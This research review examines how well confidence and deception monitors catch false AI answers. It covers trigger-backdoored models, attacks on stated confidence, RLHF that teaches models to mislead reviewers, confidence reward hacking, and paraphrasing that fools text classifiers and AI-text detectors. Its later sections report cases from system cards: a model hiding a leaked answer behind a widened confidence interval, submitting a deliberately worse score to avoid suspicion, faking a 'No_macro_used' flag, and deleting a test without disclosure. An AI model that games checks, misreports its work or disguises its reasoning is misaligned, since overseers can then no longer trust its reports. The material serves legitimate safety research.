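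On DeceptionBench, GPT-OSS's AUROC was 0.89 with all the prompts pooled but 0.60 within the Neutral and Persuasive prompts. A model could do nearly as well on the pooled prompts without DeepSeek-style reasoning or subtle judgement, by rating every answer "almost certainly correct" unless its prompt asked for a false one. The pooled score could still be useful to someone who can't see the prompt and wants to know whether an operator has told a model to lie, but it is of little use for judging deception that nobody requested.

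### False answers with high reported belief

Reported belief failed more seriously on some backdoored models, which are trained to behave differently when a particular trigger appears. Asad and colleagues used published models trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the user's message contained a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Six of the twelve versions showed the intended behaviour and gave enough usable ratings to study.

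Versions of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B triggered by a female name gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87, respectively. The Qwen version answered 97% of questions correctly without the trigger and 6% with it, but its belief ratings barely distinguished its correct answers from its triggered false ones (AUROC 0.53). In the other five versions, low belief ratings detected the false answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85.

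The researchers think these models behave as though they believe the falsehoods they learned in training. GPT-5-Nano flagged only 11% to 25% of the triggered false answers as deceptive, because the reasoning usually treated the false answer as correct. If so, the failures are closer to error than to deception, but this makes little difference to an overseer, who receives a false answer with a high belief rating either way.

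These results also show that a model that gives a false answer does not automatically report low belief in it. When training changed the models' answers, their belief ratings changed too, even though none of the models had been taught to misreport belief. The researchers note that other lie detectors have been much less accurate on models trained to lie than on models only told to lie.

### Other people can move stated confidence

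A belief report, like any stated confidence, is a surface cue, and people can influence it as well as the model. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used automated searches to find small prompt changes that lowered the confidence models stated. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and got similar results in a smaller set of tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

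The strongest attack lowered average confidence by about 30 percentage points in one setting, though its results varied widely. When changes to the wording of a question lowered confidence, the drop averaged about 20 points. The attacks often changed the answer too, so they isolated confidence less cleanly than the certainty instruction did for Qwen.

Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried did little. Rewording or randomly altering a prompt often changed the model's stated confidence even when no attacker had tampered with the prompt. Filters for suspicious text usually missed most of the manipulated prompts.

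The attacks aimed to lower confidence, which is more likely to cause false alarms than to hide wrong answers. Obadinma and Zhu expect attacks to have less room to raise confidence because the models already state high confidence. The models they tested are also old by current standards. But one finding bears directly on deceptive models. Explicit instructions about confidence shifted it by very large amounts, while deleting most of the words in a question changed average confidence by less than 15 points.

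This seems to conflict with Qwen's steady reported belief under the Inflated Falsehood prompt. The difference may be because a single confidence score mixes belief with commitment, so an instruction about tone can change it. Asking about the two separately may make reported belief less sensitive to such instructions. However, none of the five prompts told a model to claim that its false answer was true, so they tested only whether pressure on tone changes reported belief.

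### What happens when confidence pays

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) gave a language model a reason to misreport its chance of being right. The model reports either high or low confidence, and a user then decides whether to do a task herself or pay the model a fee to attempt it. The model keeps the fee even if it fails, but a failure may make the user less willing to hire it again.

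The researchers told the model its true probability of success to rule out honest misjudgement. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, compared with 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, so its reports still carried some information.

The next experiment used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and let the model estimate its own chance of being right. Its average stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and about 19 points inside it. The reports also became less useful for ranking answers by likely correctness, as the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 74.0%.

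This comes closer to testing reported belief than the experiments on commitment do, because the model was reporting its chance of being right. Arghal and colleagues supplied the incentive in a prompt and did not train the model to deceive. Even so, a modest reason to exaggerate removed about half of the difference between right and wrong answers.

The researchers also found that, for a purely self-interested agent, honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium of their two-round game. If the user assumes that every report is honest, she will blame bad luck when a confident report is followed by failure, so the agent loses nothing by bluffing. The model bluffed only 72% of the time in situations where the theory predicts that an agent always will. This was apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would accept a confident report, and not because it was avoiding deception. On average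 it estimated a 68% chance that she would accept, when she was certain to.

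## Does ordinary training reward sounding sure?

Ordinary training can make a model sound surer without making it more accurate, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training seems to discourage expressions of doubt more than it rewards emphatic certainty, and that is enough to weaken a monitor that looks for hedges.

### How training can strengthen a tone

Developers train many chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. The chat model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers can also replace the people with a judge, a language model prompted to grade answers.

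If people prefer a confident tone, the reward model can learn that preference along with their preference for correct answers. Suppose a right answer scores two points more than a wrong one, and an unhedged answer scores one point more than a hedged one. On a question the chat model can't answer, it can't easily gain the two points, but it can gain one by dropping the hedge. Hedges would then disappear from wrong answers, and a monitor that relies on hedges to spot those answers would miss them.

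*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model scored plain statements at 4.03 on average, statements with expressions of certainty at 0.82, and hedged statements at −1.86. In data from human raters, the researchers also found a bias against hedges but none in favour of certainty. The raters may have been rejecting errors rather than the hedges themselves, because hedged answers are more often wrong.

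Models may sound sure partly for reasons unrelated to rewards. *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026) traced models' stated confidence back to influential training examples. The results suggest that models may imitate generic expressions of certainty instead of relying on evidence about the answer. But training can also make a model sound less sure, as happened with one of the small models that Gani and colleagues studied, which sounded much less sure after training on long reasoning traces.

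### Machine judges and hedges

To tell whether a judge marks an answer down for its hedging or its content, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) did this with a benchmark called EMBER, which starts with answers that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added an expression of certainty, such as "very confidently", or of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", to these answers, and people checked the results. The judge then saw the question, a reference answer and the reworded answer, and decided whether the reworded answer was correct. Because the judge had the reference answer, the tone should have made no difference.

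The table shows how often five judges accepted 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Plain | With certainty | With doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Adding phrases of doubt to correct answers made GPT-4o reject about a fifth of the ones it had accepted. Some of those rejections may be defensible, because a judge could read one of the added phrases, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", as a refusal to answer. Adding certainty didn't make GPT-4o accept more wrong answers. It rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 83.3% when they sounded emphatic.

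In a second task, judges chose between a right and a wrong answer without a reference answer. When only the right answer contained a hedge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Hedges barely affected human judges, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. But they marked only 100 answers in each style and had reference answers, which people who rate chatbots often lack.

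Newer judges are less sensitive to tone. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had ranked and made the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. This reversed 35.3% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts, but only 10.3% of o4-mini's and 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. For seven reward models, the figure ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since across all twelve biases in the study, 384 of Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 291 changed from wrong to right.

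In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges, including recent models such as Kimi K3, compare pairs of answers on 87 qualities. They then checked how often the answer with more of each quality was the one that people, AI models or benchmarks had marked as better. The more confident answer was marked as better 65.2% of the time and the more hedged answer 54.3% of the time, so hedged answers did not do worse overall.

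These are only associations, and confident answers may win because they are more often right. Even so, a reward model trained on such data could learn to use confidence as a shortcut, and would then score a confident tone more highly even when the answer is wrong.

### Persuasive wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. One small model was trained with reward models to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Another wrote programs and was rewarded for passing each program's two simplest tests. Human reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program.

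| Task and reward | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that reviewers approved increased by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct barely rose. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often.

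Besides sounding surer, the trained models invented convincing quotations and statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the reviewers' own tests. An activation probe that detects a deliberately backdoored model almost perfectly did little better than guessing on these models.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs may explain much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482, so the model often had no way to find the answer. The reward models' input did not include the passage. When they reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

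Chandna and colleagues then used a newer model that could read whole passages, let it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the passage too. With these changes, true accuracy rose substantially during training. But they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that hiding the passage simulates reviewers who have no time to check it.

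The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much RLHF misleads people when developers set it up properly, but better evidence about what can happen when a model trains against a judge that can't check its answers.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models can also favour high confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to copies of the same answer, from 0 to 3 out of 10 on one copy and from 7 to 10 on another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

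They also trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with ordinary RLHF, where the prompts didn't ask for a confidence score, and with a version where a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one. In that second version, an ordinary reward model scored the answer together with its stated confidence. The table shows how well Llama's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones after each kind of training, when it answered without first writing out its reasoning.

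| Benchmark | AUROC before RLHF | After ordinary RLHF | After RLHF that scored confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Scoring confidence lowered Llama's AUROC below that of the model before RLHF in 11 of 12 comparisons, across six benchmarks and two ways of prompting. The effect on Mistral was smaller and less consistent.

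Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF also makes calibration worse, but their results for Llama are more mixed. After ordinary RLHF, Llama's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons, partly because the model became more accurate. The damage was clearest when a biased reward model also scored the stated confidence, which a monitor would later rely on. The error then rose in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

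### Rewarding accurate confidence

The same kind of training can improve calibration if the reward is better designed. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people liked and low confidence on answers they rejected. The second removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adjusts the reward by:

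2 × (answer's score − recent average score) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

At a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores 0.5 above average gains 0.4 points, and one that scores 0.5 below average loses 0.4.

On CommonsenseQA, again with direct answers, Llama's calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary RLHF, 0.12 with the first correction and 0.05 with the second. The AUROC hardly changed (0.58, 0.56 and 0.58), so the corrections improved calibration but not how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The gains also varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama got only about one in ten right with direct answers, and its calibration error stayed at 0.80 or higher with either correction.

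Both corrections still depend on a reward model's score for the answer. A more direct approach checks the answer against the truth. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Damani and colleagues with the first successful use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning and calibration together. Damani and colleagues' scheme gives one point for a right answer, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. A model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right.

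If a developer doubles the penalty, training can favour deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of getting a question right. If it does its best and states 25%, it gets −0.125 whether it is right or wrong. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states 0%, it gets 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They found it on practical datasets when the reward allowed it, and worked out conditions that remove the incentive. Some rewards that meet those conditions penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. The trained models tended to lean towards whichever error was penalised less.

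This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models overconfident. But the method needs training questions with definite right answers, and Tan and colleagues used reading comprehension and mathematics. Success on those wouldn't show that a model's confidence is also accurate when it gives open-ended advice that is hard to grade.

### When a monitor's score becomes the target

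Like the reward models that never saw the passage, a text-based confidence monitor often reads an answer without the evidence needed to check it. If developers reward a model for high monitor scores, training can raise those scores by changing how the model words its answers, even if the model has no hidden aim and doesn't know about the monitor.

Selecting answers by their scores has a milder effect, which occurs even without further training. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 30% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones were hedge-free, so the monitor accepted 240 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Suppose the system writes five versions of each answer, all equally right or wrong, and shows the user a hedge-free version if there is one. If the versions vary independently, about 83% of the right answers and 23% of the wrong ones will have a hedge-free version, so the monitor would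 accept about 666 right answers and 45 wrong ones.

The accepted answers would still be about 94% right, down from 96%, but more than four times as many mistakes would reach users. Training could weaken the link between hedges and errors more than selection can, because it can make wrong answers without hedges more common, while selection only chooses among the versions a model already writes.

Feedback can also be indirect, as when a company tries several prompts or model versions and keeps the one whose answers its monitor flags least often. Fewer flags could mean that the answers contain fewer mistakes or only that they hedge less, and the company can't tell which from the monitor's scores alone.

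## How easily does rewording fool a text classifier?

Rewording can get most lies past a text classifier if the writer sees the classifier's score after each attempt. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword invented personal stories that a classifier had confidently labelled as invented. After rewording, the classifier labelled 90.6% of them as true. This classifier judged whether people were telling the truth, not whether a model's answer was correct, but like many text-based confidence monitors, it relies on patterns learned from labelled examples and cannot check a text's claims.

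### Verbal cues to lying

Psychologists have long argued that true and invented accounts differ in wording. People describing a real experience tend to include more sensory detail, while people inventing one tend to use more words about thinking. These differences are small. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) report in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* that single word-based cues distinguish lies from truths with only 55.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Looking only for verifiable details gives 59.7%.

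Trained classifiers combine many cues and do better. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 of them and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%. Newer technology has hardly improved accuracy, and classifiers based on large language models were about one percentage point less accurate than simple statistical ones. Accuracy fell by almost five points when researchers tested a classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, so some of the labels used to measure accuracy are probably wrong.

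### Rewriting true and invented stories

Pfründer and colleagues trained a classifier to detect invented stories, using 4,542 stories from a public collection. Some of the writers described an event from their own recent past, and others invented a story from a short summary of someone else's event. On another 505 stories from the collection, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.86. It caught 83% of the invented stories but also labelled 27% of the true ones as invented.

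The rewording task used only the 262 test stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Human participants and Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, then tried to make true stories look invented and invented stories look true. They had up to ten attempts at each story, received the classifier's label and confidence after each one, and stopped as soon as the label changed. Their versions had to keep the meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length.

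Llama and the participants each produced 330 series of attempts. The researchers kept 278 of Llama's and 223 of the participants', for a total of 501. They dropped a Llama series if any version in it was too short, and a participant's series if the participant failed attention checks. They also dropped the 70 human rewrites that independent readers rated as the poorest match for a summary of the story.

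| Result | Llama 3.3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| Truths that passed as lies | 4.2% | 52.2% |
| Average loss of confidence in the correct label, lies | 59 points | 39 points |
| Average loss of confidence in the correct label, truths | 9 points | 34 points |
| AUROC after rewording | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Llama was much better than people at disguising lies, and it needed fewer attempts to reach its largest effect (an average of 2.4, compared with 4.2 for people). But it could rarely make a true story look invented. Two other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, showed the same imbalance, though it was weaker in Qwen.

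One possible reason is that Llama's ordinary writing resembles what the classifier had learned to treat as truthful. On a combined measure of sensory, contextual and emotional detail, people's rewrites scored higher than the original stories when they were meant to look true, and lower when they were meant to look invented. Llama's rewrites scored higher in both cases.

A control experiment supports this. Pfründer and colleagues asked Llama to paraphrase the same stories once, without mentioning lies or a classifier, and 35.4% of the lies then passed as true. When Llama was trying to fool the classifier, 53.8% passed on the first attempt, so plain paraphrasing achieved roughly two thirds of that success rate. Some of the change could be because the stories were chosen for their extreme scores, which almost any edit will tend to make less extreme. But the true stories had extreme scores too,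 and plain paraphrasing moved them by only about one point.

### Why AUROC stayed at 0.77

After Llama's rewording, the classifier caught only 9% of the lies, but its AUROC was still 0.77. This is possible because a lie can cross the classifier's fixed threshold and escape detection while still ranking below most of the true stories.

Suppose the score is the classifier's estimate that a story is true, and it labels anything below 0.5 as a lie. A lie that starts at 0.10 and gains the average 59 points ends at 0.69. A true story that starts at 0.90 and loses the average 9 points ends at 0.81. The true story still scores higher, but both are above 0.5, so the classifier doesn't label either as a lie.

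On the 262 selected stories, rewording lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.77, a larger drop than the comparison with the original 0.86 implies. The 0.86 was measured on all 505 test stories, including many that were harder to classify. Before rewording, every truth in the selected stories scored at least 0.8 and every lie at most 0.2, so the classifier ranked them perfectly.

The lies moved a long way towards "truthful", but the true stories started near the top of the scale and moved slightly down on average, so Llama's style did not push every story towards "truthful". The order of the stories probably stayed mostly intact partly because Llama stopped once a lie crossed 0.5, often before it had overtaken the true stories. Pfründer and colleagues do not test this explanation, and the AUROC might have fallen further if Llama had continued.

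A stricter threshold would catch some of the reworded lies, but it would also raise more false alarms. The classifier already mislabelled 27% of ordinary true stories at a threshold of 0.5. A writer who could see the scores could also keep rewording a lie until it passed the new threshold.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Research on detectors of AI-written text shows the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested DetectGPT, then a well-known detector, with a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts. Paraphrasing cut the share of AI texts it caught from 70.3% to 4.6%. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model with detectors' scores as the reward. In under a day, this lowered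 one detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63 with little loss of fluency, and made the model harder for other detectors to recognise.

Those results are old, and the paraphrasing program that Krishna and colleagues used no longer defeats most detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested the program on nine detectors. AUROC rose for five of them, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. The table shows five of the nine detectors.

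| Detector | AUROC, before → after paraphrasing | AI texts caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.85 → 0.94 | 74% → 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL version) | 0.76 → 0.91 | 58% → 53% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.72 → 0.81 | 23% → 19% |
| Lastde | 0.84 → 0.81 | 41% → 18% |
| RADAR | 0.87 → 0.86 | 24% → 21% |

Shill and Nandi explain that paraphrasing made the AI texts' scores more uniform. Suppose a detector flags texts that score above 0.7, and nearly all human texts score below 0.5. If half of the AI texts score 0.9 and half score 0.2, the detector flags half of them and ranks the rest below many human texts. If paraphrasing moves them all to 0.6, the detector flags none of them, but AUROC rises because they now rank above nearly every human text. Krishna and colleagues had already recommended reporting how many AI texts a detector flags at a low, fixed false alarm rate instead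 of relying on AUROC.

Honest writers edit their text too. When Shill and Nandi applied the same changes to human and AI texts, none of the improvements in AUROC remained statistically significant. Some changes invisible to readers made detectors flag almost all human texts, although cleaning up the text beforehand reversed this. A threshold that works on unaltered text can therefore both miss AI text and flag human text once the text changes.

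Commercial rewriting tools can be more effective than that older paraphraser. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on AI rewrites of 642 research abstracts. At first, Pangram missed 14% to 19% of the rewrites and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%, depending on when the abstracts were published. After one commercial tool reworded them, both detectors missed at least 96%.

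Newer detectors can do better on reworded text. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, used an open rewriting model to disguise AI-written versions of US government texts. Four detectors had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69 on the rewrites, while Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a list of options, reached 0.86. But at a false alarm rate of 5%, Jev missed 43% of the rewrites. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for that rate on the same human texts they used for the test, so Jev would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

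Rewording can weaken detection even when nobody is trying to evade it. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which trained detectors lost 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy on AI answers that had been translated, summarised or paraphrased. Xia linked detectors' failures on new kinds of text to changes in features such as verb tense and pronoun frequency, which have little to do with who wrote the text.

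Better training helps to some extent. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) found that detectors trained on paraphrased examples kept their accuracy when the test texts were paraphrased too. This is good evidence that training helps against kinds of rewording developers can anticipate, but weaker evidence that it helps against new ones. Krishna and colleagues defended against paraphrasing by searching a database of everything a model had written. This caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts and avoids the theoretical bound on detectors that judge text alone. But the search only identifies where a text came from, so it wouldn't help a confidence monitor decide whether an answer is right.

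### Did the meaning stay the same?

If a rewrite changes the facts, its success in fooling a classifier is not due to wording alone. Wang and colleagues checked 11 commercial rewriting tools and found that each one changed or dropped a number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quotations, but ten of the tools altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the relevant documents. *PADBen* (2025), another test of detectors, also found that repeated paraphrasing shifts the meaning of a text.

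But evading detectors doesn't seem to require such changes. Rewrites by the open model that Wang and colleagues used lost less than 3% of numbers and about 1% of names, yet still got past the four weaker detectors most of the time. Across the commercial tools, they found no reliable relationship between keeping details and evading detection.

The evidence on the personal stories is less complete. Independent readers thought Llama's rewrites matched a three-sentence summary about as well as the originals did, but a summary leaves out most details. Llama's versions contained fewer references to time on average. In one story about breakfast with a niece, Llama left out that the outing began at around nine. Some of its success in fooling the classifier may have come from small changes in content.

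### What carries over to confidence monitors

AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks answers, so it can miss rewording that pushes wrong answers above a threshold. Suppose the clinic's monitor scores right answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.4, and holds everything below 0.7 for a pharmacist to check. If rewording raised every wrong answer to 0.75, the AUROC would still be 1, but all the wrong answers would reach patients unchecked.

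The 90.6% success rate should not be carried over in the same way. It applies to lies that the classifier had caught with high confidence, so it doesn't predict what share of all lies would pass. The classifier also seems to have learned patterns specific to one collection of stories. On four other collections, including hotel reviews and trial testimony, its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.61. Its training gave it no way to check whether someone really had breakfast with a niece, but a confidence monitor with some medical knowledge could recognise bad advice about ibuprofen however the chatbot phrased it.

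The original stories were also informal human writing, often with spelling mistakes, and Llama's rewrites were so different that a simple program could tell the two apart almost perfectly. A chatbot's answers are already in a model's style, so paraphrasing them might change a monitor's scores much less. But Xia found that confidence estimates often change when someone rewords the prompt and often stay the same when the answer's meaning changes, so they could be vulnerable to rewording too.

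Rewording works much better when the rewriter gets feedback from the classifier. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite invented stories from the same collection, with only one attempt at each. A simple classifier based on word counts was 64% accurate on the original stories and 63% accurate when GPT-4o rewrote them to convince human readers. Its accuracy fell to 51%, about the level of guessing, when the prompt included the classifier's score for the story and the words that influenced that score most.

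A deployed model would not normally see its monitor's scores while writing an answer. It could still have learned from them earlier if developers had trained it against those scores, as Nicks and colleagues did with detectors. It might not need the scores at all if the monitor relies on cues that are easy to guess, such as hedges.

Llama failed to make true stories look invented, but models would probably have more success fooling confidence monitors. Llama seemed unable to identify which features make a story look invented, whereas any current model can sound unsure, as GPT-4o did when it reworded answers for the EMBER benchmark. A model with a reason to seem less capable than it is could easily word its answers that way.

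## Have models disguised what they know or can do?

At least one model has deliberately understated its confidence without being asked to. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came across an answer it wasn't allowed to see, then made itself look less certain to avoid suspicion. Known cases like this are very rare. Models have disguised far more when researchers asked or trained them to, but those experiments are better evidence of what models can do than of what they would do unprompted.

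### A confidence interval chosen to look normal

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes one such episode. The model had to estimate a number and was told not to read certain database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the results included the answer. Without mentioning this, the model submitted the leaked number as its estimate, along with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value. It knew the exact figure but deliberately widened the interval, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

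Suppose the number was 0.917. Someone who estimated it from incomplete data might report 0.91, with a range of 0.87 to 0.95. If the model answered 0.917 with a range of 0.916 to 0.918, a reviewer might wonder how it could be so sure. The same answer with a range of 0.88 to 0.95 would look like good, ordinary work.

The width of an interval is a surface cue, and here the model could control it, had a reason to do so, and had some idea of what a reader would notice. It also chose a level of confidence that looked normal, which is probably the hardest disguise to detect from wording. An overseer might notice over many answers that the intervals contained the true value too often, but could not detect the disguise from a single interval.

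The submitted number was correct, though, so a monitor that estimates whether answers are right would have had no error to catch. The interval hid how the model knew the answer. A model that can do this could presumably also put a normal-looking interval around a number it knew to be wrong, but that didn't happen here.

Anthropic describes what appears to be the same episode slightly differently elsewhere in the document. There, the model tried to solve the question independently after seeing the answer, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. The accounts differ on whether it submitted the leaked number or its own estimate, but in both it made its submission look less well informed than it was.

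The researchers also examined the model's activations for patterns they had linked to particular concepts. They found nothing concerning when the model wrote the search query, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, patterns linked to cheating and privileged information became active. Patterns linked to avoiding suspicion and to strategic manipulation were active while the model chose the interval. This makes an innocent explanation, such as ordinary caution, less likely. But the model's written reasoning had already revealed the plan, so anyone who could read that reasoning didn't need the activations.

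Anthropic says that earlier versions of Mythos Preview took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden, and then tried to hide them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, and found none from the final version. Anthropic adds that the rate could be higher where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

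These rates include only the cases monitoring noticed, and a model that writes out its plan is much easier to notice than one that doesn't. A customer reading only the final answer would have seen an accurate estimate with a reasonable interval. The low rates are still decent evidence that the model rarely planned cover-ups openly, since it had little apparent reason to hide its reasoning selectively.

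### A worse result chosen to look honest

The final version of Mythos Preview did something similar in a test. To look for sandbagging, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts with the most worrying scores and classified one as possible sandbagging.

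In that test, Mythos Preview had to train a model on some data and submit predictions for other data. It used administrator access to find the correct values and the scoring code, then built unfairly accurate models with them. It compared several possible submissions by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predictions and correct values. One had an error of almost zero, and Mythos Preview reasoned that this would look suspicious if anyone checked. After wavering, it submitted one with an error of 0.89. The test was pass or fail, so the larger error did not affect its result.

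Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to seem less capable. The model had also read a comment in the scoring code that called using this loophole an interesting capability to observe, and it cited the comment as a possible justification. Still, it submitted a worse result than it could have, so that a reviewer would mistake the result for ordinary work.

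Monitoring found no clear cover-ups by the final version, but this case makes that finding a little less reassuring. Although the severe behaviour seems to have become rarer, the final version could still adjust its results to suit a suspicious reader.

In four of the test's other transcripts, Mythos Preview found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and submitted a worse-scoring answer. Someone who compared only the submitted scores with the best possible ones couldn't tell this honest behaviour from the disguised cheating, but the reasoning traces showed the difference.

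Anthropic had not seen this kind of disguise in similar tests of earlier Claude models, and suggests that those models may have found fewer opportunities to cheat. Such opportunities seem to be common now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that cheats will often have a reason to make its results look ordinary, though it may not hide the cheating.

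### Misleading signals without a stated plan

In both cases, Mythos Preview wrote its plan in its reasoning. Anthropic also found two training episodes in which the model did something misleading without mentioning the likely motive in its reasoning.

In one, the model had instructions not to use macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and began its script by setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The script never used that variable, and Anthropic thinks the model was trying to fool an automated check. In the other, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test. It then truthfully reported that all five target tests passed, but didn't mention the deletion.

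The researchers investigated the motives using an activation verbalizer, a model trained to turn another model's activations into short descriptions. In the first episode, the descriptions included phrases about signalling to checkers and possibly cheating detection. In the second, the descriptions for about 10% of the tokens mentioned grading. The model's written reasoning did not mention a grader in either episode.

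The descriptions are not fully reliable, because an activation verbalizer can invent details. Anthropic also didn't test whether the model's apparent awareness of a grader affected what it did. The text shows the false variable and the missing disclosure, but the explanation for them depends on this less certain evidence.

The false variable resembles the checking phrases that SELFDOUBT counts. In both cases, a line of text that is easy to write could make a monitor trust the work more.

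### Overconfidence in a later model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a more common problem that involves no obvious attempt at concealment. Anthropic says it found no sandbagging or attempts to evade oversight when it monitored internal use. But when it used automated summaries to inspect more than a million of the model's training transcripts, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. In others, the model gave a different answer from the one it had settled on internally.

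People who tried Opus 5 before its release similarly complained that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and often retracted them theatrically. On a benchmark of factual questions, its accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Claude Opus 4.8's, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher. Both could rise because Opus 5 declined fewer questions.

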